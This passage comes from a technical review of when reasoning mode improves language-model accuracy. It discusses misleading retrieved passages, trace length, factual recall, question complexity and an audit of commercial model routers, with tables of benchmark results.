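| Wrong | Right | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.7% | 9.5% |

Reasoning turned about 70 of Qwen's correct answers and 510 of Hunyuan's into wrong ones, but it corrected many more. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. The third row also shows the most accuracy a router could add. A router that knew these outcomes in advance would have beaten always reasoning by only about one point with Qwen, but by 7.5 points with Hunyuan.

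Tests from 2026 also found that the harms from reasoning were mostly small. Reasoning corrected far more of StartLux-Decision's uncertain answers than it made wrong, although it lowered Qwen3-32B's HumanEval score by about seven points. Nobody outside the companies that make Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can run the same comparison on those models, because they have no direct mode.

### Misleading documents

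Many systems add retrieved documents to the question, and some of those documents are wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by placing short passages before each science question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote six passages for each question: two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading.

One question was which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant any more because it is too crowded. The right answer is "paradox". A helpful passage defined a paradox correctly, while a misleading one defined it as exaggeration for emphasis.

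| Passages added | Qwen3-8B, direct | Gain from reasoning | Hunyuan-7B, direct | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | +9.9 points | 70.1% | +13.0 points |
| One helpful | 90.3% | +6.8 | 81.6% | +7.7 |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2% | +8.7 | 73.0% | +9.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | +7.3 | 74.4% | +8.9 |
| One misleading | 76.2% | +3.7 | 69.7% | +1.5 |
| Two misleading | 74.9% | +2.2 | 63.6% | −1.1 |

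Two misleading passages lowered Qwen's accuracy by 19.2 points with reasoning on and by 11.5 with it off. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies misinformation. Accuracy did drop more with reasoning on, but the decision rule depends on which mode is more accurate after the drop. Reasoning was still more accurate in 25 of the 26 combinations of passages and models.

The results matter more for cost. Replies in reasoning mode were longest when the passages were misleading, which is also when reasoning improved accuracy least. If a right answer is worth $1, as in the first section, reasoning has to raise accuracy by 7.6 points to pay for itself. Qwen's 9.9-point gain without added passages would be enough, but its 2.2-point gain with two misleading passages would not. The questions were the same in both cases, so a router that read only the question could not have distinguished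 the two cases.

A single helpful passage restored most of the gain, even when a misleading one appeared with it. An operator might therefore be better off improving the search than turning reasoning off. Both models are small and from 2025, and stronger models may be better at rejecting false passages.

### Long traces and hard attempts

When a model answers many questions, its longer reasoning traces tend to end in wrong answers more often than its shorter ones. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that longer reasoning does harm, and some people conclude that the model "overthinks" and should stop sooner.

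Another explanation is that difficulty causes both the length and the errors. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of problems. In 60 of them, it finds a simple approach, writes about 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, it has difficulty, writes about 3,000 tokens and is right 50% of the time. The long attempts are 40 percentage points less accurate, but cutting them short would not remove the difficulty.

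Wang and Reid tested this explanation on 25 models. They had each model answer the same question many times, with some randomness, and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by at least half. A second model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that the calculated results could not influence its judgment.

For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 over all traces, so longer traces were wrong more often. The relation almost disappeared between paired traces that shared a plan. Across 13 reasoning models from several developers, the longer trace in such a pair was only 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500. The difference was 0.7 points when Wang and Reid had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the plans instead.

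Longer traces helped a few models. In a family of small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the longer trace was 1.9 points more accurate on MATH-500. Some models without reasoning training also did better with longer traces on GSM8K, by 7.9 points in one case. To see where the benefit came from, Wang and Reid classified the extra text. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference to which trace was right, but checking a result was associated with correct answers in several models.

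This strengthens the case for always reasoning, because it removes much of the apparent evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes and suggests that developers could cut repetition from the traces without losing accuracy. Cutting repetition needs more evidence, because the models wrote the short traces in these pairs without pressure to be brief. A model under that pressure might leave out the checks as well.

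### Harms that survive

Wang and Reid compared long traces with short ones, so their result does not apply to comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. Zhao and colleagues set the mode themselves and tested every question in both modes, so hard questions could not have collected in one of them. Their findings that reasoning spoiled some answers and helped less when passages were misleading therefore remain as evidence. So do the losses in following instructions, since Li and colleagues also decided when the models reasoned.

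Wang and Reid's explanation, that models write more when they struggle, could account for only some of the inverse scaling results. In some runs, Gema and colleagues told the models how long to reason, so the explanation cannot account for a harmful effect there. It could still account for the results of runs in which the models chose their own length.

Wang and Reid also found some harm when they controlled the length themselves. They had a model rewrite traces in short and long versions with the same steps, hid the numbers, and asked models to finish from each version. The long version usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 points, but on a task that requires tracking coin flips, it lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy by 20.6 points. In a separate test on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge, wordier traces hurt two of four model families. Models don't normally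 continue from rewritten traces with hidden numbers, so these results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Tight token limits can also make reasoning less accurate than direct answers, but an operator can usually fix this by raising the limit, which costs more. The next section covers simple factual questions, and a later one covers tasks that models pass at low effort and fail at high effort.

Wang and Reid's pairs may also miss one harm of longer reasoning, because both traces have to follow the same plan. A model with more room to reason might abandon a good plan for a worse one. Measuring this would require giving a model different token limits on the same questions and counting how often a higher limit led it to abandon an approach that had been working.

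## Whether visible complexity predicts the gain from reasoning

A router that uses only the question can work well only if the question's text indicates how much reasoning would help. To test this, researchers have to compare the gain from reasoning on simple and complex questions. This is hard because models often reason when they are supposed to answer directly.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

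The usual way to get a direct answer from a model is to ask for one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 29 open models, with any reasoning mode switched off. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for only the final answer, which gives the *requested* baseline. For the *forced* baseline, they wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and let it generate at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for working.

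The models often did not answer directly when asked to. On average, 43% of the answers that were meant to be direct ran past 16 tokens on GSM8K and MATH-500, as did 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult logic and language tasks. A judge model found a reasoning step in 44% to 68% of these long answers, depending on the benchmark, and in at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the answers were long.

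This unrequested reasoning makes the measured gain smaller. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, wrote long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. If long answers are as accurate as reasoned ones, reasoning can help only on the 21% of questions with short answers. The expected gain is then 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

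Which baseline to use depends on the purpose. If a team will ask its models for direct answers, Ariel and colleagues advise measuring gains against answers requested that way, since those are what its users will get. The forced baseline shows more clearly what the written steps contribute, but writing the start of a model's reply can harm the answer for reasons other than the missing steps.

For a test of complexity, the bigger problem is that models reason without being asked more often on some questions than on others. In this experiment, every 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by about 1.11 on the two maths collections. If a model writes long answers to 35% of an easy set of questions, and a second set is 60 points harder, the odds rise by a factor of 1.87 and the share rises to 50%. If written steps add 30 points on both sets, the measured gains will be 19.5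 points on the easy set and 15 on the hard one. The harder questions would seem to benefit less from reasoning only because the model already reasoned on more of them in the baseline.

The official switch in hybrid models has the same weakness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, report these results for Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and on:

| Questions | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Tokens, off | Tokens, on |
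|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.6% | 92.8% | 1,583 | 4,384 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.0% | 51.0% | 2,679 | 11,371 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 12,506 | 16,466 |

On the AIME problems, the model wrote three quarters as many tokens in "off" mode as in "on" mode. The 45-point gain there compares two kinds of long working, so it is little evidence of how the model would do if it answered directly.

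Wang and colleagues think the modes mix partly because the same parameters have to produce both. They give every layer two copies of its feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. The user's switch selects one copy for the whole reply, and the modes share everything else. Compared with ordinary training, this shortened a Qwen3-4B model's direct replies on AIME from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and raised their accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. Accuracy with reasoning on hardly differed, so the gain from reasoning fell from about 25 points to about 17. A developer can therefore change the gain on the same questions by improving the direct mode.

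The form of the question also affects how often a model reasons when it shouldn't. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A judge model found explicit reasoning in about 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and almost all replies to open-ended ones. Because each form used different questions, the researchers also rewrote a set of numerical multiple-choice questions as yes/no and open-ended questions. Qwen3-32B reasoned in 87% of its replies to the multiple-choice originals, 90% of its replies to the open-ended versions and 37% of its replies to the yes/no versions, where it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer.

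How often models reasoned varied by topic even when the question format stayed the same. On MMLU, where every question has four options, all four models that Lei and colleagues compared reasoned most often on science and maths. Qwen3-32B reasoned on 60% of those questions and 4% of humanities questions. An experiment that relies on the switch may therefore underestimate reasoning's benefit most in maths, where many routers are built on the assumption that the benefit is largest.

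Their results also show that forcing a direct answer can itself lower accuracy. On yes/no questions, a strict instruction not to reason removed nearly all visible reasoning and left accuracy almost unchanged. When they instead forced an answer by starting the reply for the model, accuracy was about nine points lower. Since the instruction had left hardly any reasoning to remove, most of that loss must come from the forcing method, and measuring the gain from reasoning against forced answers will overstate it.

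### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a question's text predicts the gain. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, they searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

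They then tested 14 models on 20 collections of questions. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The prompts made little or no difference on most questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

MMLU mixes many subjects in one format, which made it useful for finding which features predict the gain from reasoning. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. Among the remaining questions, they found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

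A router could not use this test as it stands, because it receives only the question, not the response. The apples problem contains no equals sign, but a model that works through it writes two. The 95% therefore overstates what a search for symbols in the question could achieve. A trained classifier might do better, since it can recognise a word problem that contains no symbols.

To find out why these questions benefit, the researchers separated planning from calculation. For maths problems, the model wrote its plan as a short program. It then gave the answer straight from the program, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to software that ran it. On many of the tasks, most of the gain came from working through the plan and little from having one. Running the program was usually more accurate still. This fits the earlier explanation of the apples problem, that the steps help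 by keeping intermediate results in the text. For some questions, then, an operator should consider a third option, letting the model use a calculator.

### Complexity or kind of task

An equals sign indicates what kind of task a question is, not how complex it is. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into an agreed formal system such as arithmetic, so "12 × 4" is symbolic even though it is very simple.

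Questions that need several steps but no calculation can separate the two explanations. MuSiQue is a collection of such questions, each requiring the model to connect several facts, and step-by-step prompts brought no overall improvement on it. Ariel and colleagues found much the same on HotpotQA, whose questions also require combining facts and come with ten Wikipedia passages each. The prompts are long and visibly involve several steps, but the median gain was 0.7 points. GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long, yet the top third of models by improvement gained 69 points on them. A router that ranked questions by length would therefore choose HotpotQA for step-by-step reasoning ahead of GSM8K, where it helps more.

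StrategyQA and MuSR are exceptions. StrategyQA's questions are designed to need several steps, and 10 of the 14 models tested in 2024 improved significantly on the benchmark when they reasoned step by step. Six improved significantly on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries to solve from a long story.

The 2024 results thus give good support to routers that recognise mathematics and logic, such as those that sort questions by subject. They give less support to rules that add points for length or multi-step phrasing, as LiteLLM's do. Complexity might still matter within mathematics. If written steps help by storing intermediate results, a problem with five calculations should benefit more than a problem with one, as long as the model can solve both.

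Prompts told all of these models when to reason and when to answer directly, and the researchers checked that the direct answers came early in the reply. Training has since extended the benefits of reasoning beyond mathematics and logic. For example, Qwen3-8B gained 9.9 points from reasoning on the science questions that Zhao and colleagues used. The gain also varies between models, from 2.1 to 12.7 points in a 2026 study by Preet and colleagues, which Ariel and colleagues include in a list of published claims.

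### Simple questions about facts

A question such as who wrote a book has no steps to work through, so a router based on complexity would send it for a direct answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps with such questions too. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, without access to documents or a search engine. They used SimpleQA-Verified, which has 1,000 realistic factual questions, and a set of 1,000 questions drawn from EntityQuestions that follow four patterns, such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

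Their main measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers to the same question is right. If a model has a probability p of being right on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. If it never produces the right answer, pass@k is zero for every k. Pass@k at high k therefore shows whether a model can produce a fact at all, even if it rarely does.

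Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question in each mode. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both collections, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. The benefit was often larger at high k than for a single answer. This suggests that reasoning gave the models access to facts they would hardly ever have produced directly.

To compare groups of questions, they combined all 100 values into one number, Ω (omega):

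Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k

Both sums run from k = 1 to k = 100. The part in square brackets is the relative improvement, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. The factor k gives more weight to the results for many attempts.

SimpleQA-Verified includes labels for questions that need reasoning or more than one step. The researchers called a question complex if it had either label, and simple otherwise. They found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions, because the 95% confidence intervals for the gain from reasoning overlapped between the two groups. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval for complex questions included zero. They conclude that complexity is a poor predictor of how much reasoning helps.

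That conclusion needs several qualifications, some of which Gekhman and colleagues give. Because 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one step, there are few complex questions and the confidence intervals are wide. The intervals overlap, but there could still be a sizeable difference in either direction. The simple and complex questions also cover different facts, so they may differ in more than complexity. And since all the questions are factual, the result doesn't show whether a longer maths problem benefits more from reasoning than a short one.

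Another problem with applying Ω to routing is that the decision rule uses the chance that a single answer is right, but pass@1 has a weight of only 1 in 5,050 in Ω, while values of k above 50 have three quarters of the weight. Ω also measures relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as 50% and one from 60% to 65% as about 8%, although both are five points. Complex and simple questions could therefore have similar values of Ω but differ in how many points of single-answer accuracy they gain from reasoning.

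The stronger finding is that reasoning can help even with simple questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the accuracy of a single answer from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. The SimpleQA-Verified gain is about as large as the average gain for logic tasks in the 2024 review. Questions that follow the same EntityQuestions pattern differ only in the name they ask about, so their length and grammar are almost no help in predicting whether the model will remember the answer. The name itself may help a little, since models probably know more about famous people.

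### How reasoning helps a model remember

To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off. Most of the improvement in single answers therefore came from text that contained no information.

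When the researchers kept reasoning mode on but wrote the sentence only once, the results were worse than with the long filler, so the mode alone does not explain the gain. The extra tokens themselves must have helped, probably because the model does more computation as it processes them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw no such benefit from rows of dots, but their models had not been trained to reason. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards.

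Even the best length of filler did not match real reasoning when the model had many attempts, so the content of the reasoning matters too. Much of that content consists of related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong person with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It then answered the Nepal question correctly. Across both collections, lists of facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length.

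The model recalls the facts from memory, so some are false. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Difficulty must explain part of this gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They take a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts do harm. However, some of these rates are based on only ten answers, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if false facts have no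 effect. False facts plausibly do harm, but probably less than the first comparison suggests.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, introduced mistakes into a model's reasoning to test which answers depend on its content. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps and corrupted one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the model now got the question wrong, the written step had probably affected the answer.

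| Questions | Accuracy of Gemma-2-9B | Wrong after a corrupted step: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the corrupted step more often on datasets that were harder for them. The type of mistake does not explain this pattern, because the same type, a changed number, misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems that was harder for it. The automatic labels may overstate the differences between datasets, since people who checked a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases counted 24% as misled, while the labels gave 44%. The third model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, was not misled by most mistakes and did not show the same steady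 rise with difficulty.

Difficulty here means the model's own error rate, which can have little to do with how a question looks. Among 29 MMLU subjects with the same four-option format, Gemma followed corrupted steps least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in "global facts" (53.7%), which consists of plain factual questions.

Jia and Mu call a step "decorative" when corrupting it does not change the model's answer, but the model may still need that step. It continues writing after the corrupted step, so it can redo the calculation correctly. On GSM8K, corrupting a step rarely changed the answer, yet many models lose most of their accuracy on these problems when they have to answer directly. The experiment measures how strongly the answer depends on one step, not how much accuracy the model gains from reasoning.

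### Tests of syntax and step counts

It is hard to find experiments that vary the length, grammar or number of steps of a question and measure the gain from reasoning. The best example is *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, in which Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) varied grammar by nesting clauses inside each other. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. They used sentences with up to six nested clauses and asked who did what, how many characters there were, and which events led to which.

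Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered with reasoning on and off. The table averages its results over three kinds of question and over plausible and implausible sentences.

| Nested clauses | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 84.6% | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 69.8% | 80.8% | 11.0 |
| 3 | 56.8% | 83.8% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 52.1% | 83.2% | 31.1 |
| 5 | 48.6% | 81.3% | 32.7 |
| 6 | 45.1% | 76.9% | 31.8 |

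The number of nested clauses, which a simple program could count, predicts the gain well here, at least up to four clauses. As the nesting deepened, direct answers became much less accurate, while answers with reasoning stayed accurate. The result also fits the explanation from mathematics, because the model has to keep track of which noun belongs to which verb, and written steps can store those pairs.

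Plausibility mattered as well as structure. The implausible sentences had the same grammar but described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. For the easiest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, reasoning added 13.7 points when the events were plausible and 48.9 when they were not. Madhusudan and colleagues found that Gemini and DeepSeek models tended to gain more on the plausible sentences, so texts with the same structure and plausibility can call for different routing decisions with different models. Reasoning also lowered Claude's accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5% on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause. In some of its reasoning, Claude counted the characters correctly and then abandoned the correct answer.

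Deeply nested clauses like these are rare in people's questions and in ordinary writing, so a router could seldom use this feature. The researchers also used different sentences at each level, although they built them all to the same plan.

The evidence on step counts is weaker. *RetroThinker* (2026) groups GSM8K problems by the number of steps in the official solution and compares two speech models, one with additional training in reasoning. That model was 14.8 points more accurate on three-step problems and 12.4 points more accurate on four-step ones. With six or more steps, both models were almost always wrong, which left little gain to measure. The comparison is between two systems, not two modes of one model, but it suggests that more steps don't always mean more benefit. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) similarly found that the length of reasoning mattered mainly on questions a model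 could solve some of the time.

### Simple and complex versions of the same question

Almost every comparison so far involves different questions, which may differ in topic, in how well the model knows the subject and in much else. Gekhman and colleagues say that isolating complexity would require simple and complex versions of the same question. A model would then answer both versions in both modes, and the result of interest would be

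D = (gain on the complex version) − (gain on the simple version)

An experimenter could make the apples problem more complex in three ways without changing its answer. Details about the kitchen would add length, nested clauses would complicate the grammar, and replacing "6 apples" with "2 bags of 3 apples" would add a calculation. A factual question can also be given an extra step, for example by asking for the tenth king of "the country whose capital is Kathmandu" instead of naming Nepal. Testing these changes separately would show which, if any, affect the gain from reasoning, and whether the effect is the same for calculation as for recall.

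Existing findings suggest that if reasoning helps mainly by storing intermediate results, the added calculation and perhaps the nested clauses should increase the gain, while the kitchen details should not. And if it helps with factual questions mainly by improving recall, mentioning Kathmandu should make little difference, because the model still has to recall the same king.

The measurement problems above determine the rest of the design. Both versions need the same answer format, since changing the format alone changed how often Qwen3-32B reasoned even with reasoning turned off. The experimenter should use both requested and forced direct answers and report their length. The test also needs far more complex questions than SimpleQA-Verified contains. In the invented example from the first section, the two modes have different outcomes on 23% of questions. At that rate, measuring D to within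 five points would take about 600 pairs of questions, with one run per version and mode.

A positive D would show that complexity itself makes reasoning more useful. If D were close to zero, complexity might still help a router predict when reasoning is useful, because the long questions it receives could be mostly mathematical. Checking for mathematics directly would then work better, since routing by complexity would also trigger unnecessary reasoning on long questions about other subjects.

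## Whether the hardest questions gain most, and whether routers find them

Many designers build routers to find difficult questions and give them more reasoning or a stronger model. This works well only if those questions gain the most, and often they don't, because a question can be so hard that even with more reasoning or a stronger model the answer is still wrong.

### Why the gain peaks in the middle

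The *Rasch model*, a standard tool for analysing exam results, shows why. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty d on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance. If a stronger option has ability θ₁ and a weaker one has ability θ₂, the gain from using the stronger one is

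gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

With abilities of 2 and 0, the formula gives these values:

| Difficulty | Stronger option right | Weaker option right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.04 |

The gain from using the stronger option peaks at a difficulty of 1, midway between the two options' abilities. As questions get harder, the accuracy gap widens up to that point because the weaker option loses accuracy faster, then narrows because the stronger option does. A router that sends every question above some difficulty to the stronger option will spend money at difficulty 5 for less than a tenth of the gain at difficulty 1.

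The peak gain depends only on the difference between the two abilities. If they were 2 and 1.8, the gain would be at most five percentage points on any question, so even a perfect measure of difficulty would be of little use.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models. Extending it to two modes of one model is an inference that assumes reasoning raises the model's ability by a fixed amount.

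Some experiments support the extension. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and a similar pair of DeepSeek models, on puzzles of controlled complexity. The models did as well or better without reasoning on simple puzzles, reasoning helped at medium complexity, and both versions failed on the most complex puzzles. *Think How to Think* (2025) covers the range where the benefit of reasoning grows with difficulty, using two related 7-billion-parameter models. The one trained to reason at length was 5.3% more accurate on GSM8K and 22.4% more accurate on the harder MATH-500, with about the same proportional increase in tokens on both.

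The curve also fits the earlier finding in *To Think or Not to Think* that reasoning length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time. Part of that pattern follows from grouping questions by success rate, since accuracy can't fall much on a question the model almost always fails.

Other results don't fit the formula, which can't produce a negative gain if reasoning has the higher ability. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on, in character-level tasks with one solved example in the prompt. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that long reasoning hurt performance only on the most complex questions about what people believe, where the formula predicts a gain close to zero. For two modes of one model, the curve is therefore a rough approximation that can be wrong for both the easiest and the hardest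 questions.

### An audit of commercial routers

Wang and colleagues used the formula to explain the results of their test of six routers in 14 settings. The routers came from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, Not Diamond, vLLM, Nadir and Orca. The 800 test questions came from 17 benchmarks and covered code, maths, general knowledge, office work, tool use and other tasks. For each question, the researchers recorded which model the router picked and ran that model themselves, so the same settings and prices applied to every router. They also ran 26 models on the questions and defined a question's difficulty as the share of these models that failed it.

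The baseline was a random mix of two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, with the same total cost as the router. The table shows one setting for each router. The last column measures whether harder questions went to stronger models.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random mix (points) | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
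| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.12 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.15 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | +0.18 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −0.16 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | +0.07 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | +0.05 |

None of the 14 settings beat the random mix, and 13 were significantly worse. The exception was vLLM's router, which had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to their own training questions.

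The baseline was hard to beat because its two models were well chosen. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less. A random mix of the two costing $10 per 1,000 questions scored 81.2%, slightly more than any of the 14 settings at any price. Wang and colleagues also chose this pair knowing how the other models had done, which the companies could not have known when they built their routers. When the researchers limited the mix to models available at each router's last update, five settings came within noise of the mix, but none was clearly better.

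The comparison therefore tests both the models available to a router and how well the router chooses between them. A router with a poor set of models would lose to this mix even if it chose well for every question.

### Four patterns

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to four patterns. The first is *difficulty blindness*, a weak relation between a question's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model. They measure it on pairs of questions that differ in both difficulty and the strength of the chosen model. The score is the share of pairs in which the harder question got the stronger model, minus the share in which it got the weaker one. No router scored above +0.20, which means that the harder question got the stronger model in at most 60% of these pairs.

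They argue that the usual goal, high accuracy at low cost, does little to reward better routing. To show this, they started with a weak model, gpt-oss-20b at low effort, and upgraded one fifth of the questions to Opus 5. Overall accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they upgraded the second-hardest fifth than when they upgraded the hardest. Upgrading the second-hardest fifth also worked better in all but one of the other collections they checked. This is direct evidence that, for pairs of models, the hardest questions do not gain the most.

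It also means that a low correlation doesn't prove the routing was bad. A router that upgraded the middle fifth of questions by difficulty would have a correlation of zero, and one that upgraded the second-hardest fifth would have +0.5, yet both could be good choices. The routers' losses to the random mix are better evidence of a problem.

In the second pattern, *length reversal*, routers in five settings tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models, even though those questions tended to be harder. This saves money because upgrading a question costs less when its answer is short. Upgrading the 20% of questions with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy for $1.03 per 1,000 questions. Upgrading the hardest 20% scored 1.6 points higher but cost about 67 times as much.

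Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking", but the decision rule in the first section recommends the same thing, since it uses tokens where each one adds the most accuracy. The problem is that an accuracy score counts a one-word reply and a finished spreadsheet equally, although the spreadsheet may be worth far more to the user. An operator who can estimate those values can use a different λ for each kind of request. Wang and colleagues instead assign every answer the average price of its model. This removes the incentive to favour short answers, but these prices no longer match the operator's bill.

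The third pattern is routing by source, which they call *semantic matching*. In most settings, the router sent nearly all the questions from a benchmark to one model. Within a single benchmark, a question's difficulty usually had little or no relation to the strength of the model that received it. The model trained in *When2Think* (2026), which chooses its own mode, followed difficulty more closely, reasoning on about 20% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and more than 70% of the hardest.

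The fourth is a poor choice of models. Orca spread the questions over 96 models, while the Nadir settings used only Claude models and had no good cheap option. Even with perfect knowledge of difficulty, the best pair of models was at most one point less accurate than the best larger set, so intermediate models added little.

### Routing with perfect knowledge of difficulty

To avoid these patterns, Wang and colleagues built their own router, which sends a question to Opus 5 if its predicted difficulty is above a threshold and to Gemini 3.7 Flash otherwise. The router predicts difficulty from another model's internal activity as that model processes the question, a technique covered in the next section. They report that it did no better than random, although all six researchers work for Fastino Labs, an AI company, and might have been expected to favour their own design.

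The table compares this router with the random mix on question categories its predictor was not trained on. The last column shows a hypothetical router that is given every question's difficulty and upgrades the hardest first.

| Cheap model paired with Opus 5 | Budget per 1,000 questions | Random mix | Their router (points) | Perfect knowledge of difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $10 | 81.2% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
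| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $40 | 81.5% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $10 | 57.4% | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $40 | 63.2% | −0.7 | −6.4 |

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the cheap model, all the differences are within noise, as expected when the two models are so close in accuracy. The results with gpt-oss-20b are more informative because there was plenty of accuracy to gain. On a $40 budget, upgrading the hardest questions first scored 6.4 points lower than upgrading questions at random. Both models often fail the hardest questions, and the answers tend to be long, so the same budget pays for fewer upgrades. In the invented example in the first section, a perfect measure of difficulty also scored slightly below the random mix.

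### Whether to spend money on questions that no model solves

Wang and colleagues nevertheless want routers to send the hardest questions to the stronger model. They propose a scoring method that counts a question as hard if at least half of the 26 models failed it, as happened with 26.2% of the test questions. A router scores well if it sends many of these to the stronger model and answers the easy ones accurately and cheaply. Its accuracy and cost on the hard questions don't count, so it gets credit for sending a question to the stronger model even if no model can solve it.

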